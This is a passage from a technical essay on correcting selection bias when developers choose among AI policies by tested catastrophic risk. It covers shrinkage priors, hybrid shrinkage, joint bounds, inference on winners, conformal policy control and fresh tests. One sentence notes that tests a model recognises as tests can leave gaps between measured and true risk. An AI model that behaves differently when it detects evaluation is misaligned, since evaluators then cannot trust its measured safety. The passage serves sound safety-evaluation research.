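In the A-and-B example, the probability of the observed results (no failures for A, one for B) is 13.5% under the first prior and 0.9% under the second, a ratio of about 15. Nearly all of this evidence comes from B's failure, because failures this infrequent would be unusual in a group of harmless policies and very dangerous ones. A developer that began with equal confidence in the two priors should therefore prefer B. To prefer A, it would need to have begun at least 46 times as confident in the second prior as in the first.

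Without that failure, the data would barely distinguish the two priors. The probability that five policies each get through 1,000 runs without a failure is 63% under the first prior and 89% under the second. Yet the posterior mean for each policy after that result is 8.3 in 100,000 under the first prior and 0.9 in 100,000 under the second.

The average risk of the group is just as uncertain. The prior that best fits five clean records gives every policy a risk of zero, so empirical Bayes would leave all five estimates at zero. A full hierarchical model avoids this, but its estimates depend mostly on the distribution the analyst chose for the prior's parameters. Even if the five policies shared a single risk, by the rule of three that risk could be as high as 6 in 10,000.

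Larger groups with some failures are more useful. In the earlier example of 20 policies with a true risk of 1 in 10,000 and 10,000 runs each, about 20 failures occur in total, spread among the policies roughly as we would expect by chance if they all had the same risk. A hierarchical model would usually estimate that the policies have similar risks and move the estimates for the seven or so policies with no failures most of the way from zero to 1 in 10,000.

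However, shrinkage doesn't help the developer choose among the clean policies. In the variant where half the policies are ten times safer than the rest, every clean policy gets the same posterior mean, so the developer is as likely as before to pick one of the riskier policies.

If the errors are normally distributed, a team can estimate how much the true risks vary by subtracting the error variance from the variance of the estimates. This method is unreliable when there are few policies. In the example where the correct weight is 50%, a team with ten policies would commonly get a weight between 5% and 66%, while a team with a hundred would commonly get one between 42% and 56%.

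Abadie and Kasy (2017), in *The Risk of Machine Learning*, studied how the shape of the group affects the best way to shrink. They compared three standard methods:

- *Ridge* moves every estimate the same proportion of the way to the centre.
- *Lasso* moves every estimate by the same fixed amount, stopping at the centre.
- *Pretest* moves estimates near the centre all the way there and leaves the others alone.

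Ridge had the smallest estimated error for the effects of neighbourhoods on children's later incomes, which varied smoothly. Pretest did best for the effects of conflict on arms companies' share prices, where most effects were close to zero and a few were far from it. Lasso did best in an analysis of wages. Abadie and Kasy prove that choosing the amount of shrinkage from the data works almost as well as choosing it with perfect knowledge, but only when many quantities are being estimated. A safety team comparing hundreds of model versions might have enough quantities, but a ministry comparing four rules does not.

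### Hybrid shrinkage

Shrinking every estimate by the same proportion can overcorrect the estimate for an option that really is different from the rest. The Meta team's method reduces the correction for estimates far from the group mean. Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues (2026) give the details in an extended paper with the same title.

Let $d_i$ be the distance between an estimate and the group mean. Ordinary shrinkage uses the same prior variance $\omega^2$ for every option. The hybrid method replaces it with

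$$\omega_i^2=\frac{d_i^2+\omega^2}{4}$$

and then applies the usual formula. The estimate moves towards the mean by

$$\frac{4\sigma_i^2\,d_i}{d_i^2+\omega^2+4\sigma_i^2},$$

which approaches zero as $d_i$ grows. When $\sigma_i$ and $\omega$ are both 1, the corrections are:

| Distance from the group mean | Ordinary correction | Hybrid correction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 0.89 |
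| 3 | 1.5 | 0.86 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 0.38 |

The team simulated experiments and kept only those with a statistically significant benefit. When the prior was correct, ordinary shrinkage removed the selection bias completely, while the unadjusted estimates were too high. Then the team made the prior wrong in three ways:

- **Wrong mean:** The analysis assumed a mean effect of zero when the true mean was higher. Ordinary shrinkage got worse as the true mean rose. The hybrid method was more robust to large errors in the assumed mean, though ordinary shrinkage remained better when the error was small.
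- **Heavy tails:** A few true effects were much larger than a normal distribution would allow. In the most extreme cases, ordinary shrinkage did worse than no correction. The hybrid method always did better than no correction.
- **Hidden selection:** The simulated company kept experiments that did well on two measures, but the analysis used only one. The hybrid method had less bias than ordinary shrinkage when the two measures were strongly correlated, but a larger mean squared error.

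Hidden selection is likely with AI policies because developers seldom choose on risk alone. If a developer picks a model that looks both safe and useful but corrects only the risk estimate, the correction doesn't account for the selection on usefulness.

Mudd and colleagues also compared each method's estimates from 167 real Meta experiments with the results when Meta repeated those experiments on new samples. Ordinary shrinkage reduced the average error by 12% compared with no adjustment, and the hybrid method reduced it by 21%. Even a perfect estimate would have shown some error, because the repeats were noisy too. In the 2025 version, the 90% intervals had about the right coverage for all three methods, including the unadjusted one, so adjustment mainly improved the estimates themselves in this sample.

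A developer should be wary of using the hybrid formula to find the safest policy. It reduces the correction for extreme estimates, which makes sense if a few options are truly exceptional and the errors are normally distributed. If the errors have heavy tails, an extreme estimate is more likely to result from a large error, so it needs more correction. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves a related result, that optimising an imperfect measure can make the true outcome worse if the gap between the measure and the true goal has long tails. Tests that miss a route to catastrophe, or that a model recognises as tests, can produce such gaps.

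Formulas based on normal errors also fail when a test finds no failures. The usual estimate of the standard error is then zero, so both the ordinary and the hybrid formula treat the risk estimate as exact and leave it at zero. The gamma formula still gives a risk estimate above zero.

### When the prior is wrong

*Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) notes that the guarantee against average surprise fails if the chooser's prior differs from the real distribution. People express ignorance by spreading their beliefs widely, so their priors will generally be too wide, and shrinkage with such a prior removes only part of the bias.

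If the true risks of ten policies have a mean of 5% and a standard deviation of 1 percentage point, and each estimate has a standard error of 1 point, the policy with the lowest estimate has an average true risk of 3.9%.

| Assumed mean and standard deviation | Average reported risk of the chosen policy |
|---|---|
| No shrinkage | 2.8% |
| 5% and 1 point (correct) | 3.9% |
| 5% and 2 points | 3.3% |
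| 5% and 0.5 points | 4.6% |
| 4% and 1 point | 3.4% |

None of these mistakes affects which policy the developer picks, because the estimates are equally precise. Each wrong prior also gives a better figure than no shrinkage. With the right standard deviation, shrinkage makes the average gap worse only if the assumed mean is below 2.8% or above 7.2%. So when failures are common and the tests are reasonably precise, a rough prior is usually good enough.

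A commenter in the 2019 forum discussion objects that the proof of no average surprise holds for any prior, including one with no connection to reality, so it can't guarantee anything about real outcomes. The commenter's example is someone who wants the coin most likely to land heads and doesn't know that all the coins are fair. Suppose there are 1,000 coins, the chooser flips each one ten times, and the prior treats every long-run frequency of heads as equally likely. The chance that at least one coin lands heads all ten times is 62%. The posterior mean for such a coin is 11/12, or about 92%, although its true frequency is 50%.

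In the commenter's second version, one coin really does favour heads. With more than 9,360 coins flipped ten times each, the chooser can be less likely to find it than someone picking at random, because some fair coin will probably have a perfect record.

Another participant replied that the example doesn't show a fault in the chooser's reasoning, since the critic knows something about the coins that the chooser doesn't. That defends the chooser's rationality but not the figure of 92%. A hierarchical model is a better answer. If every frequency of heads were equally likely, about 91 of the 1,000 coins would land heads exactly five times, and another 91 would do so ten times. Because the coins are fair, about 246 would land heads five times and only about one would do so ten times. The results for the group would show that the prior was far too wide, and a model fitted to them would move the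 estimate for the lucky coin most of the way back to 50%. Results from five AI policies with no failures can't reveal a bad prior in this way.

### Are the priors realistic?

Luke Muehlhauser's *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* calls the Bayesian solution "rather straightforward", but one of its first readers replied that it wasn't obvious what prior to use. Christian Smith, who worked at the charity evaluator GiveWell, expanded on that doubt in *The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* on his website, Coverage Critic.

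He accepts that shrinkage may work very well for an organisation with many past estimates and precise measurements of the outcomes. But most decisions about charities have no such records. Recommending Bayesian methods anyway is what the writer David Chapman calls a *wrong-way reduction*, an apparently simple solution to a hard problem that depends on something people usually lack.

Christian Smith considers two substitutes for data. One is to treat all possibilities as equally probable, which he says is sometimes a great rule of thumb and sometimes a terrible one, because "a state of ignorance is not a probability distribution". The other is intuition. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, would rather state an intuition openly than use a formula that leaves out most of what he knows. Smith agrees that intuitions deserve attention but denies that they amount to a prior. If Karnofsky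 could describe his prior, he could do the calculation explicitly. Calling his approach a Bayesian adjustment suggests a precision it doesn't have.

Two priors that both seem to express ignorance can rank policies A and B in opposite order. If every failure rate from 0% to 100% is equally probable, the posterior mean is $(x+1)/(n+2)$, which is about 100 in 100,000 for A and 5 for B, so A looks twenty times as dangerous. If every order of magnitude is equally probable, with no lower limit, the estimates stay at 0 for A and 2.5 for B, so A looks perfectly safe.

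Defenders of priors reply that every way of choosing depends on unproven assumptions, and that a prior at least makes them explicit. They also argue that Christian Smith's alternatives don't escape the curse. He suggests favouring options that look good under several models, but an option can also do well under several models by luck. Smith later agreed that judging options from many angles "definitely doesn't make the Optimizer's Curse a non-issue". A reader of titotal's 2026 post still prefers that approach to a Bayesian correction of explicit estimates, arguing that successful forecasting systems in most fields use it.

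Shrinkage also has a mathematical justification that doesn't require a trustworthy prior. As Abadie and Kasy recount, James and Stein proved in 1961 that for three or more quantities estimated with normally distributed errors of equal variance, some shrinkage estimator has a smaller mean squared error than the raw estimates, whatever the true values are. But this result concerns the average error over the whole group, so it doesn't guarantee an accurate estimate for the selected policy. It also assumes normal errors, which are the wrong model for rare failures.

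Christian Smith's objection is stronger for rarer AI outcomes. OpenAI has forecast 20 kinds of misbehaviour before a release and measured them afterwards, which gives it the kind of record he says a data-driven prior needs. For catastrophes, there are no outcomes to compare with the estimates. A developer could base a prior on forecasts of common misbehaviour, but nobody knows whether errors in estimates of rare catastrophes follow the same pattern.

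A developer that can't defend a single prior can still try several. In the example, B's estimated risk is between 2.5 and 5 in 100,000 under all four priors, while A's ranges from 0 to 100 in 100,000. This shows that B's estimate depends mostly on test results and A's mostly on assumptions, but it doesn't show which policy is safer.

### Does Bayes beat Goodhart?

Abram Demski doubts that Bayesian methods would solve the problem, even with carefully chosen priors. In *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* (2019), he withdraws his earlier claim that they overcome "regressional Goodhart", the form of Goodhart's law in which random error makes the best-looking option disappointing. Using a slightly wrong model to choose between options is risky, and he sees no reason why using a weighted average of many slightly wrong models should be fundamentally different. Averaging may only allow a somewhat harder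 search before the method fails.

The no-surprise proof assumes that the prior is correct. Bayesian methods often need only a weaker assumption, *realizability*, which means that at least one of the hypotheses under consideration is true. Demski argues that realizability is also unrealistic, because the world is more complicated than any model someone inside it can build. Without it, beliefs may never settle, no matter how much data is collected.

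Demski would rather aim for *calibration*, which requires estimates that no systematic adjustment would improve. For example, if policies with a posterior mean of 1 in 1,000 failed twice that often, a calibrated developer would learn to double such figures. Bayesian learning doesn't guarantee calibration. He also concedes that calibration doesn't protect against extreme cases that the developer has rarely seen, and catastrophes are extreme cases.

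Demski also worried that a hard search may accept a bad result under the true hypothesis to get better results under the others. In the worst case, he suggested, a hypothesis with less than half the total weight may have no influence on the choice. Stuart Armstrong, whose proposal Demski was criticising, agreed that realizability is necessary, but replied that a hypothesis with little weight still limits the choice if it predicts steep losses. Demski accepted that such information helps, but was not sure that it solves the problem completely.

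Armstrong's reply is fairly strong for catastrophic risk. Suppose a developer gives 99% of the weight to models in which a policy is perfectly safe and 1% to a model in which it is certain to cause a catastrophe within a year. The average risk is 10 in 1,000, well above the limit of 4 in 1,000 used earlier. When the acceptable risk is that low, a pessimistic model can rule out a policy even with very little weight, but only if the developer includes that model in the average.

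This condition matters most in large searches. The 2023 *AISC team report* on optimisation and Goodhart's law observes that the actions that look best are usually far from the cases designers have data on, so the chooser depends heavily on prior beliefs about how reliable the measure is. In the earlier search of a million policies, the lowest estimates were 0.1 in 1,000. For each policy with that estimate that was as safe as it looked, about a hundred others had a hidden hazard and a true risk of 100 in 1,000. A prior with these frequencies gives any policy with that estimate a posterior mean of about 99 in 1,000. The developer would reject these policies and release an ordinary one, with a risk of 1 in 1,000.

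The prior wouldn't have to be accurate. The developer would reject the lowest estimates as long as it thought hidden hazards occurred in at least about 1 in 110 million policies, so it could underestimate their frequency ten-thousandfold and still make the same choice. But if it left hidden hazards out of the prior altogether, it would treat the estimate of 0.1 as genuine, and shrinkage would give no protection.

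## Fresh tests, joint bounds and cautious selection

A developer can correct for selection even without a defensible prior for the policies' true risks. It can test the chosen policy again, calculate upper bounds on risk that hold jointly for every policy it compared, or adjust the chosen policy's risk figures to account for how it was selected. These methods require more test runs or give wider bounds, and most of them don't change which policy is chosen.

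### Fresh tests

Suppose the developer picks policy $i^*$ from its first round of tests, then runs that policy on new tests and gets the estimate $\hat r'_{i^*}$. The errors in the new tests had no influence on the choice, so

$$E[\hat r'_{i^*}\mid i^*]=r_{i^*}.$$

The fresh estimate is right on average for whichever policy won, provided the new tests are unbiased for each policy. If both rounds of tests miss a hazard, both estimates are biased. If the developer releases the policy regardless of the new result, the regret stays the same.

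A fresh test for rare failures is expensive. By the rule of three, the developer needs about 3 million runs without a failure to show at 95% confidence that one policy's risk is below 1 in a million. At 10 cents a run, that costs $300,000. A policy whose true risk is 1 in 10 million, a tenth of the limit, still has a 26% chance of failing at least once in those runs and so not passing the test. If the developer decides beforehand to tolerate one failure, it needs 4.7 million runs, and the same policy then passes 92% of the time.

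After a failed test, the developer will be tempted to try the runner-up, then the third policy, and so on until one passes. Doing so would bring back the selection bias. If ten policies each have a true risk of exactly 1 in a million, there is a 40% chance that at least one gets through 3 million runs without a failure.

One remedy is to divide the 5% error rate among the tests in advance, allowing 2.5% for the first, 1.25% for the second, and half the previous share for each later one. The total can't exceed 5%, however many policies the developer tests. The required number of failure-free runs rises from 3.7 million for the first policy to 4.4 million for the second and 5.1 million for the third. The same rule applies if the developer repairs a policy after a failed test. The repaired policy also needs new tasks, because the old ones influenced the repair.

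#### Splitting the data instead

If the developer can't run new tests, it can choose a policy using part of its existing data and evaluate that policy using the rest. The choice then gets worse because it rests on less data. With three policies whose true risks are one standard error apart, the developer picks the safest 73% of the time using all the data and a little over 60% of the time using half.

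Cross-fitting recovers some of what is lost by splitting the data, because it swaps the two halves and averages the results. But the two halves may select different policies, and then the average isn't an estimate for either one. Iyengar and colleagues point out that dividing data into a few batches also tends to make the estimated loss too high, because each round builds its decision from less data than the final one. Their correction calculates the bias from a formula and uses all the data. In a test with a portfolio of 40 assets and 100 observations, the uncorrected estimate of the loss was too low and the estimate from five-batch cross-validation was too high. Their formula's estimate was close enough to the truth to identify the best setting. The formula requires detailed knowledge of how the decision depends on the data, which a developer may have for a portfolio formula but not for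 a language model.

Splitting requires more samples when analysts evaluate a policy with a predictive model. Bastani and colleagues count four separate samples in the most effective version, two for choosing the policy and two for evaluating it. Each step needs one sample to train a model and another to apply it. Even four samples do not remove a bias that both models share.

### Joint bounds

A joint bound lets the developer use the same tests for choosing and for reporting. Suppose it compares 20 policies and calculates an upper limit for each, with an error rate of $0.05/20=0.0025$ instead of 0.05. The chance that any of the limits is too low is at most

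$$\sum_{i=1}^{20}0.0025=0.05 .$$

All 20 limits therefore hold simultaneously with at least 95% confidence, and so does the limit for whichever policy the developer picks. This doesn't require the errors to be independent. The limit also holds whatever the reason for the choice, such as picking the cheapest policy or the most useful one.

With no failures in $n$ runs, the limit for each of $k$ policies is $\ln(k/0.05)/n$. In the earlier example of 20 policies with 10,000 runs each, a policy with a clean record gets a limit of 6 in 10,000, twice the figure from the rule of three. To get the limit below 1 in a million, the developer needs these numbers of failure-free runs:

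| Policies compared | Runs per policy | Runs in total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 million | 3.0 million |
| 20 | 6.0 million | 120 million |
| 1,000 | 9.9 million | 9.9 billion |

A joint bound requires only slightly more testing per policy as the list grows, but the developer has to do that testing for every policy. A small first round followed by a fresh test of the winner usually takes far less testing. A joint bound is more useful when several people will choose from the same list. If a regulator publishes joint 95% bounds for 20 systems, buyers can pick different systems for different reasons, and the guarantee covers all their choices.

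Dividing the error rate by the number of policies makes the limits wider than necessary when the estimates share most of their errors. If all the estimates err by the same amount, a limit wide enough for one policy is wide enough for all. Statisticians who know how the errors are correlated can calculate a narrower joint band.

### Inference on winners

Joint bounds correct for selection even when selection had little effect. If one policy's estimated risk is far below the rest, luck probably didn't determine which policy was chosen, and its ordinary limit needs little correction. *Inference on Winners* (Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey, 2019) develops an interval that adapts to how close the estimates were.

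Take two policies whose estimates have independent normal errors with standard error $\sigma$, and suppose A wins with an estimate of $\hat r_A$. Had A's estimate been above B's, the developer would have chosen B. So among the occasions when A wins and B's estimate is $\hat r_B$, A's estimate follows a normal distribution cut off at $\hat r_B$. For a true risk of $r_A$, the probability of an estimate as low as the one observed is

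$$\frac{\Phi\big((\hat r_A-r_A)/\sigma\big)}{\Phi\big((\hat r_B-r_A)/\sigma\big)} .$$

The value of $r_A$ that makes this probability 50% is a *median-unbiased* estimate, meaning that it is too high as often as it is too low. The value that makes it 5% is an upper limit at 95% confidence. These are the results when A's estimate is 3% and the standard error is 1 percentage point:

| B's estimate | Median-unbiased estimate for A | Adjusted upper limit for A | Ordinary upper limit for A |
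|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 3.0% | 4.7% | 4.6% |
| 3.5% | 4.1% | 9.1% | 4.6% |
| 3.1% | 9.8% | 33% | 4.6% |

The adjustment is almost zero when A's estimate is far below the cut-off, but an estimate just below it is compatible with such a wide range of true risks that the adjusted limit is too high to be useful. *Post-Selection Inference for Partially Identified Parameters* (2024) describes the same problem for a policy that barely satisfies a condition for selection. A joint bound for the two policies would put A's limit at 5.0% in all three rows.

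Andrews and colleagues therefore also offer a hybrid, which caps the adjusted interval with a joint bound at a higher confidence level. With a cap at 99.5% confidence, A's limit in this example could never exceed 5.8%. In every setting simulated in *Infer-and-widen, or not?* (2024), the hybrid gave narrower intervals on average than a rival method, but Berman and colleagues found in their own simulations that its intervals were wider than necessary.

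The cap also weakens the guarantee. For each policy that might win, the fully adjusted interval contains the true risk in 95% of the cases where that policy wins. The hybrid interval reaches 95% only on average across all winners, so it could do worse for one winner and better for another. *Flexible Inference for Winners with Conditional Validity* (2026) explains when the difference matters. Someone who asks how well drug A works because A won the trial needs the stronger guarantee, but the weaker one may be enough for someone who asks about the winning treatment, whichever it is. Similarly, a hospital about to install a particular AI system needs the stronger guarantee, while the weaker one may be enough for a regulator checking whether published limits hold across many releases.

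In data from an experiment on matching donations to charity, Andrews and colleagues found that their corrected estimates for the best-performing offer fell below the offer's ordinary confidence interval. They also applied the method to neighbourhoods chosen for children's later economic prospects. In simulations based on the neighbourhood data, shrinkage reduced the selection bias but did not eliminate it. The corrected estimates for the real neighbourhoods were lower and more uncertain than the ordinary ones, but were still strong evidence that moving there was beneficial.

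The theory assumes normal errors with known sizes and correlations, which is a reasonable approximation for large samples of common outcomes. This assumption doesn't suit a test with one failure or none, so a developer would need limits based on counts for such a test. Andrews and colleagues also stress that they take the rule for choosing a policy as given and only evaluate the result.

### Choosing by the upper limit

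A developer can pick the policy with the lowest upper limit on risk instead of the one with the lowest estimate. Both rules select the same policy when all are equally well tested, at least if the errors are normally distributed. Poorly tested policies have upper limits far above their estimates, so under this rule they lose the advantage they get from noisy estimates.

In the earlier example of a well-tested older policy (standard error 0.5 points) and nine riskier newer ones (standard error 2 points each), picking the lowest estimate finds the safest policy about 5% of the time. Picking the lowest upper 95% limit finds it 67% of the time, and using limits that hold jointly for all ten policies raises this to 92%.

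The developer can apply the same rule to the comparison in which two reasonable priors disagreed. Policy A had no failures in 1,000 runs, so its upper limit is 300 in 100,000. Policy B had one failure in 40,000 runs, so its limit is about 12 in 100,000. B has the lower limit, so the developer picks it without having to say how risks are distributed among such policies.

Bastani and colleagues mention several methods that choose the policy with the best cautious bound on its improvement. The developer should still report a joint bound for the winner, because the lowest of several individual 95% limits is too low more than 5% of the time.

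The main objection to the rule is that it favours familiar policies. Suppose the older policy has a true risk of 5% and a single newer one has a true risk of 3%, with the same standard errors as before. Choosing the policy with the lowest estimate picks the safer one 83% of the time, but choosing the policy with the lowest upper limit picks it only 41% of the time. A policy with no tests at all has an upper limit of 100%, so it can never be chosen, however safe it is.

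More testing can answer this objection, though it can't fix a risk model that omits a hazard. If the developer runs four times as many tests on the newer policy, the standard error of its risk estimate halves, and the developer finds the safer policy 85% of the time. But if a policy gets more data only by being in use, the developer keeps choosing the older policy and never collects the data that could show the newer one is safer. Choosing by upper limit therefore works best alongside a plan to test the most promising of the poorly understood options.

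### Conformal Policy Control

It may also be possible to adopt a new policy partially. Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, start from a policy known to be safe and calculate how far an AI system can move from it towards a better-performing but untested one. They build an allowance for selection bias into the choice itself. Their procedure has five steps:

1. The developer runs the safe policy and records each action and whether it caused harm.
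2. It trains a new policy for better performance, and keeps some of the records aside for calibration.
3. It defines a series of compromises between the two policies. No action's probability may exceed a cap, set at $\beta$ times its probability under the safe policy, before the program rescales the probabilities to add up to 1.
4. For each compromise, it estimates the risk by reweighting the calibration records. An action that the compromise takes four times as often as the safe policy counts four times as much.
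5. It raises $\beta$ from a low value and stops before the estimated risk, plus a margin, first exceeds the tolerance $\alpha$.

Writing $\pi_0(a\mid x)$ and $\pi_1(a\mid x)$ for the probabilities that the safe and new policies take action $a$ in situation $x$, the compromise is

$$\pi^{(\beta)}(a\mid x)\;\propto\;\min\big(\pi_1(a\mid x),\ \beta\,\pi_0(a\mid x)\big).$$

Suppose an agent can either ask a person for approval, which never causes harm, or act directly, which causes harm 10% of the time. The safe policy acts directly in 10% of cases and the new policy in 90%. The developer tolerates a 4% risk of harm.

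| Cap $\beta$ | Share of cases in which the agent acts directly | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1/9 or less | 10% | 1% |
| 1/3 | 25% | 2.5% |
| 2/3 | 40% | 4% |
| 1 | 50% | 5% |
| 9 or more | 90% | 9% |

With unlimited records, the developer would choose a cap of 2/3. Because its records are limited, it has to add the margin, which is calculated as if the next action were certain to cause harm and had the largest possible weight. If the harm rate in the records matches the true one, the agent can act directly in about 36% of cases with 1,000 records and in only 20% with 100.

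#### The guarantee and its assumptions

If harm is measured from 0 to $B$, Prinster and colleagues prove that the average harm under the chosen compromise is at most

$$\alpha+\max(\alpha,\,B-\alpha)\,\varepsilon .$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the average proportional change in the chosen cap when one record is replaced by another. The second term is small when no single record has much influence on the cap.

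The proof assumes a safe policy whose true risk is within the tolerance. It also assumes that situations keep arriving with the same frequencies as before and that the developer can calculate each policy's probability for each action. The formula applies to exact weights, which take too long to compute, so the experiments used approximations. The guarantee covers the average risk over situations and possible sets of records, so the risk in one kind of situation may be much higher than $\alpha$.

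For catastrophic risk, the main obstacle is that the tolerance is so small. Even if the agent never departs from the safe policy, the margin with $n$ records is at least $1/(n+1)$ when harm is scored as 0 or 1. A tolerance of 1 in a million therefore requires about a million records without harm before the agent can change its behaviour. Each record must also have very little influence. If $\varepsilon$ were 1 in 1,000, the guaranteed limit would be about 1 in 1,000, which is a thousand times the tolerance.

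#### Results on three tasks

The first task was to remove false claims from a language model's answers to medical questions. Prinster and colleagues used it to test a related method for setting a threshold, which they developed alongside policy control. A program scored each claim for confidence and deleted those below the threshold. For every target tested, the share of false claims among those remaining was at or below the target, and the method kept at least as many true claims as the alternatives.

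The other two tasks tested policy control itself. In one, a program chose which records to learn from in three data sets, which covered robot arms, aerofoil noise and healthcare use. The researchers marked some records as off limits and set a tolerance of 20% for choosing them. The program stayed within that tolerance while its predictions improved, and in some cases it predicted better than an unrestricted version.

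In the third task, a small language model proposed sequences for an artificial problem that resembles the design of biological molecules. Without control, more than 80% of its proposals were soon invalid. Tolerances above 60% gave slightly better final results than no control, probably because the model wasted fewer attempts on invalid sequences.

These results show that some caution can improve performance when a violation only wastes an attempt. They provide little evidence about catastrophes, because the tolerances were hundreds of thousands of times higher than 1 in a million.

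### Inference-aware policy optimization

Prinster and colleagues limit how far a new policy departs from a safe one in order to control its risk. *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2025) also limits the departure, but so that a later test can confirm the benefit. The method uses records of past decisions made with known probabilities, such as those from a randomised trial. A new policy that differs greatly from the old one matches few of those decisions, so its estimated improvement is noisy and may fail a significance test even if the policy is better.

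Their method looks for policies with a high expected *z-score*, which is the estimated improvement divided by its standard error:

1. Analysts train a model on part of the data to predict the effect of each decision on each person, and how noisy that effect is.
2. They calculate the policies that offer the best available combinations of predicted improvement and expected z-score.
3. They pick one of these policies before looking at the outcomes in the held-out data. Trying several would bring selection back.
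4. They evaluate that policy on the held-out data, reweighting past outcomes to match its decisions.

When there is one treatment and a control, the calculation has a simple form. If the treatment should help person $n$ by $\tau_n$, and the variance of the estimate for that person is $\eta_n$, the policy raises the probability of treatment by

$$\min\left(\frac{N\zeta\,\tau_n}{2\,\eta_n},\ 1-\pi_n\right),$$

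where $N$ is the number of people, $\pi_n$ is the old probability and $\zeta$ sets how far the policy moves overall. It makes the largest changes where the benefit is large and well measured.

In a two-person version of one of their examples, both people benefit equally from a treatment, but one person's outcomes are ten times as noisy as the other's. Treating both gives an expected z-score of 2.0. The most cautious policy barely changes the treatment of the person with noisier outcomes, which raises the z-score to 10 but gives up about half the improvement.

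Bastani and colleagues tried the method on a trial of 22 text-message reminders for flu vaccination. They trained their models on about 475,000 patients and held back about 203,000 for testing. The model predicted that sending each patient the message with the best estimated effect would raise the vaccination rate by 20%. On the held-out patients, the estimated gain was 3.5% and wasn't statistically significant. Using the method, they found a policy with a similar estimated gain that was significant at the 95% level, and another with half the gain that was significant at the 99% level. The model's predictions for these policies were also far too optimistic, so the held-out test was still necessary.

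They also simulated three versions of refugee placement. When no placement could improve employment, the method correctly found no significant gain. When small gains were possible, it found policies whose gains were significant at the 99% level, but the policy with the highest predicted gain did not reach significance at 95%.

A developer could use this approach for misbehaviour that is common enough to count. It might randomly assign sessions to different safeguards, then learn which safeguard suits which kind of task. The method works by reweighting recorded outcomes. The vaccine trial had many to reweight, since about a quarter of its patients got vaccinated, but a developer whose records contain no catastrophes can't use the method to estimate any policy's effect on them.

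### When a correction changes the decision

If only risk matters and the policies are equally well tested, no correction improves on picking the policy with the lowest estimate, as Berman and colleagues also found in their simulations. A correction matters when the developer compares the chosen policy's risk with something besides the risks of the other candidates.

#### An acceptable-risk threshold

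The earlier example had ten policies, standard errors of 1 percentage point and a release limit of 4%. The developer could apply the limit in three ways. For each, the table gives the chance of release when all ten policies have a true risk of 5%, and the chance that the good policy gets through when one has a true risk of 2% and the other nine are at 5%.

| Condition for release | All ten at 5%: any release | One at 2%: release of that policy |
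|---|---|---|
| Lowest estimate is below 4% | 82% | 90% |
| Winner's joint upper limit is below 4% | 0.2% | 28% |
| Winner's upper limit from a fresh test is below 4% | 0.4% | 58% |

Both corrections prevent nearly all releases when every policy is too dangerous, but they also block the good policy much of the time. The fresh test blocks it less often but requires about a tenth more testing. A regulator that wants to approve more good policies without approving more bad ones needs larger tests.

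#### A well-measured status quo

A policy already in use often has a long record, so its estimated risk is close to its true risk, and it wasn't chosen for having the lowest of several noisy estimates. If its risk is 4% and ten new policies each have a true risk of 5%, a developer that switches whenever the lowest of the ten new estimates is below 4% will switch 82% of the time. Each switch will raise the risk by one percentage point.

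Berman and colleagues warn that correcting too much is also harmful here, because removing bias usually makes an estimate noisier. Suppose the best new policy has an estimated risk of 3.0% with a standard error of 0.5 points, which puts it two standard errors below the status quo's 4.0%. A correction might raise the estimate to 3.2% and the standard error to 0.7 points. The gap would then shrink to 1.1 standard errors, and a developer that requires strong evidence before switching would keep the old policy, even if the new one is safer.

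In their simulations of two-option experiments, no correction was best for every purpose. Cross-fitting removed bias best when the options were similar, while the uncorrected estimate did best when they were very different. A developer doesn't know beforehand which case applies, but a fresh test of the new policy gives an unbiased estimate in both.

#### Risk traded for benefit

A developer may accept somewhat more risk for a more useful system. Suppose a catastrophe would cost $1 billion and the current policy has a well-measured annual risk of 2 in 1,000. The developer tries 20 faster versions, each worth an extra $2 million a year, and the lowest estimated risk among them is 3 in 1,000. The extra risk appears to cost $1 million a year, so that version seems worth releasing. If a fresh test puts its risk at 5 in 1,000, the extra risk costs $3 million a year and the developer should keep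 the current policy.

When the versions also differ in usefulness, selection favours overestimated benefits as well as underestimated risks. A fresh test that measures only the risk leaves the benefit estimate too high, so the developer may still deploy a version whose benefit doesn't justify its risk.
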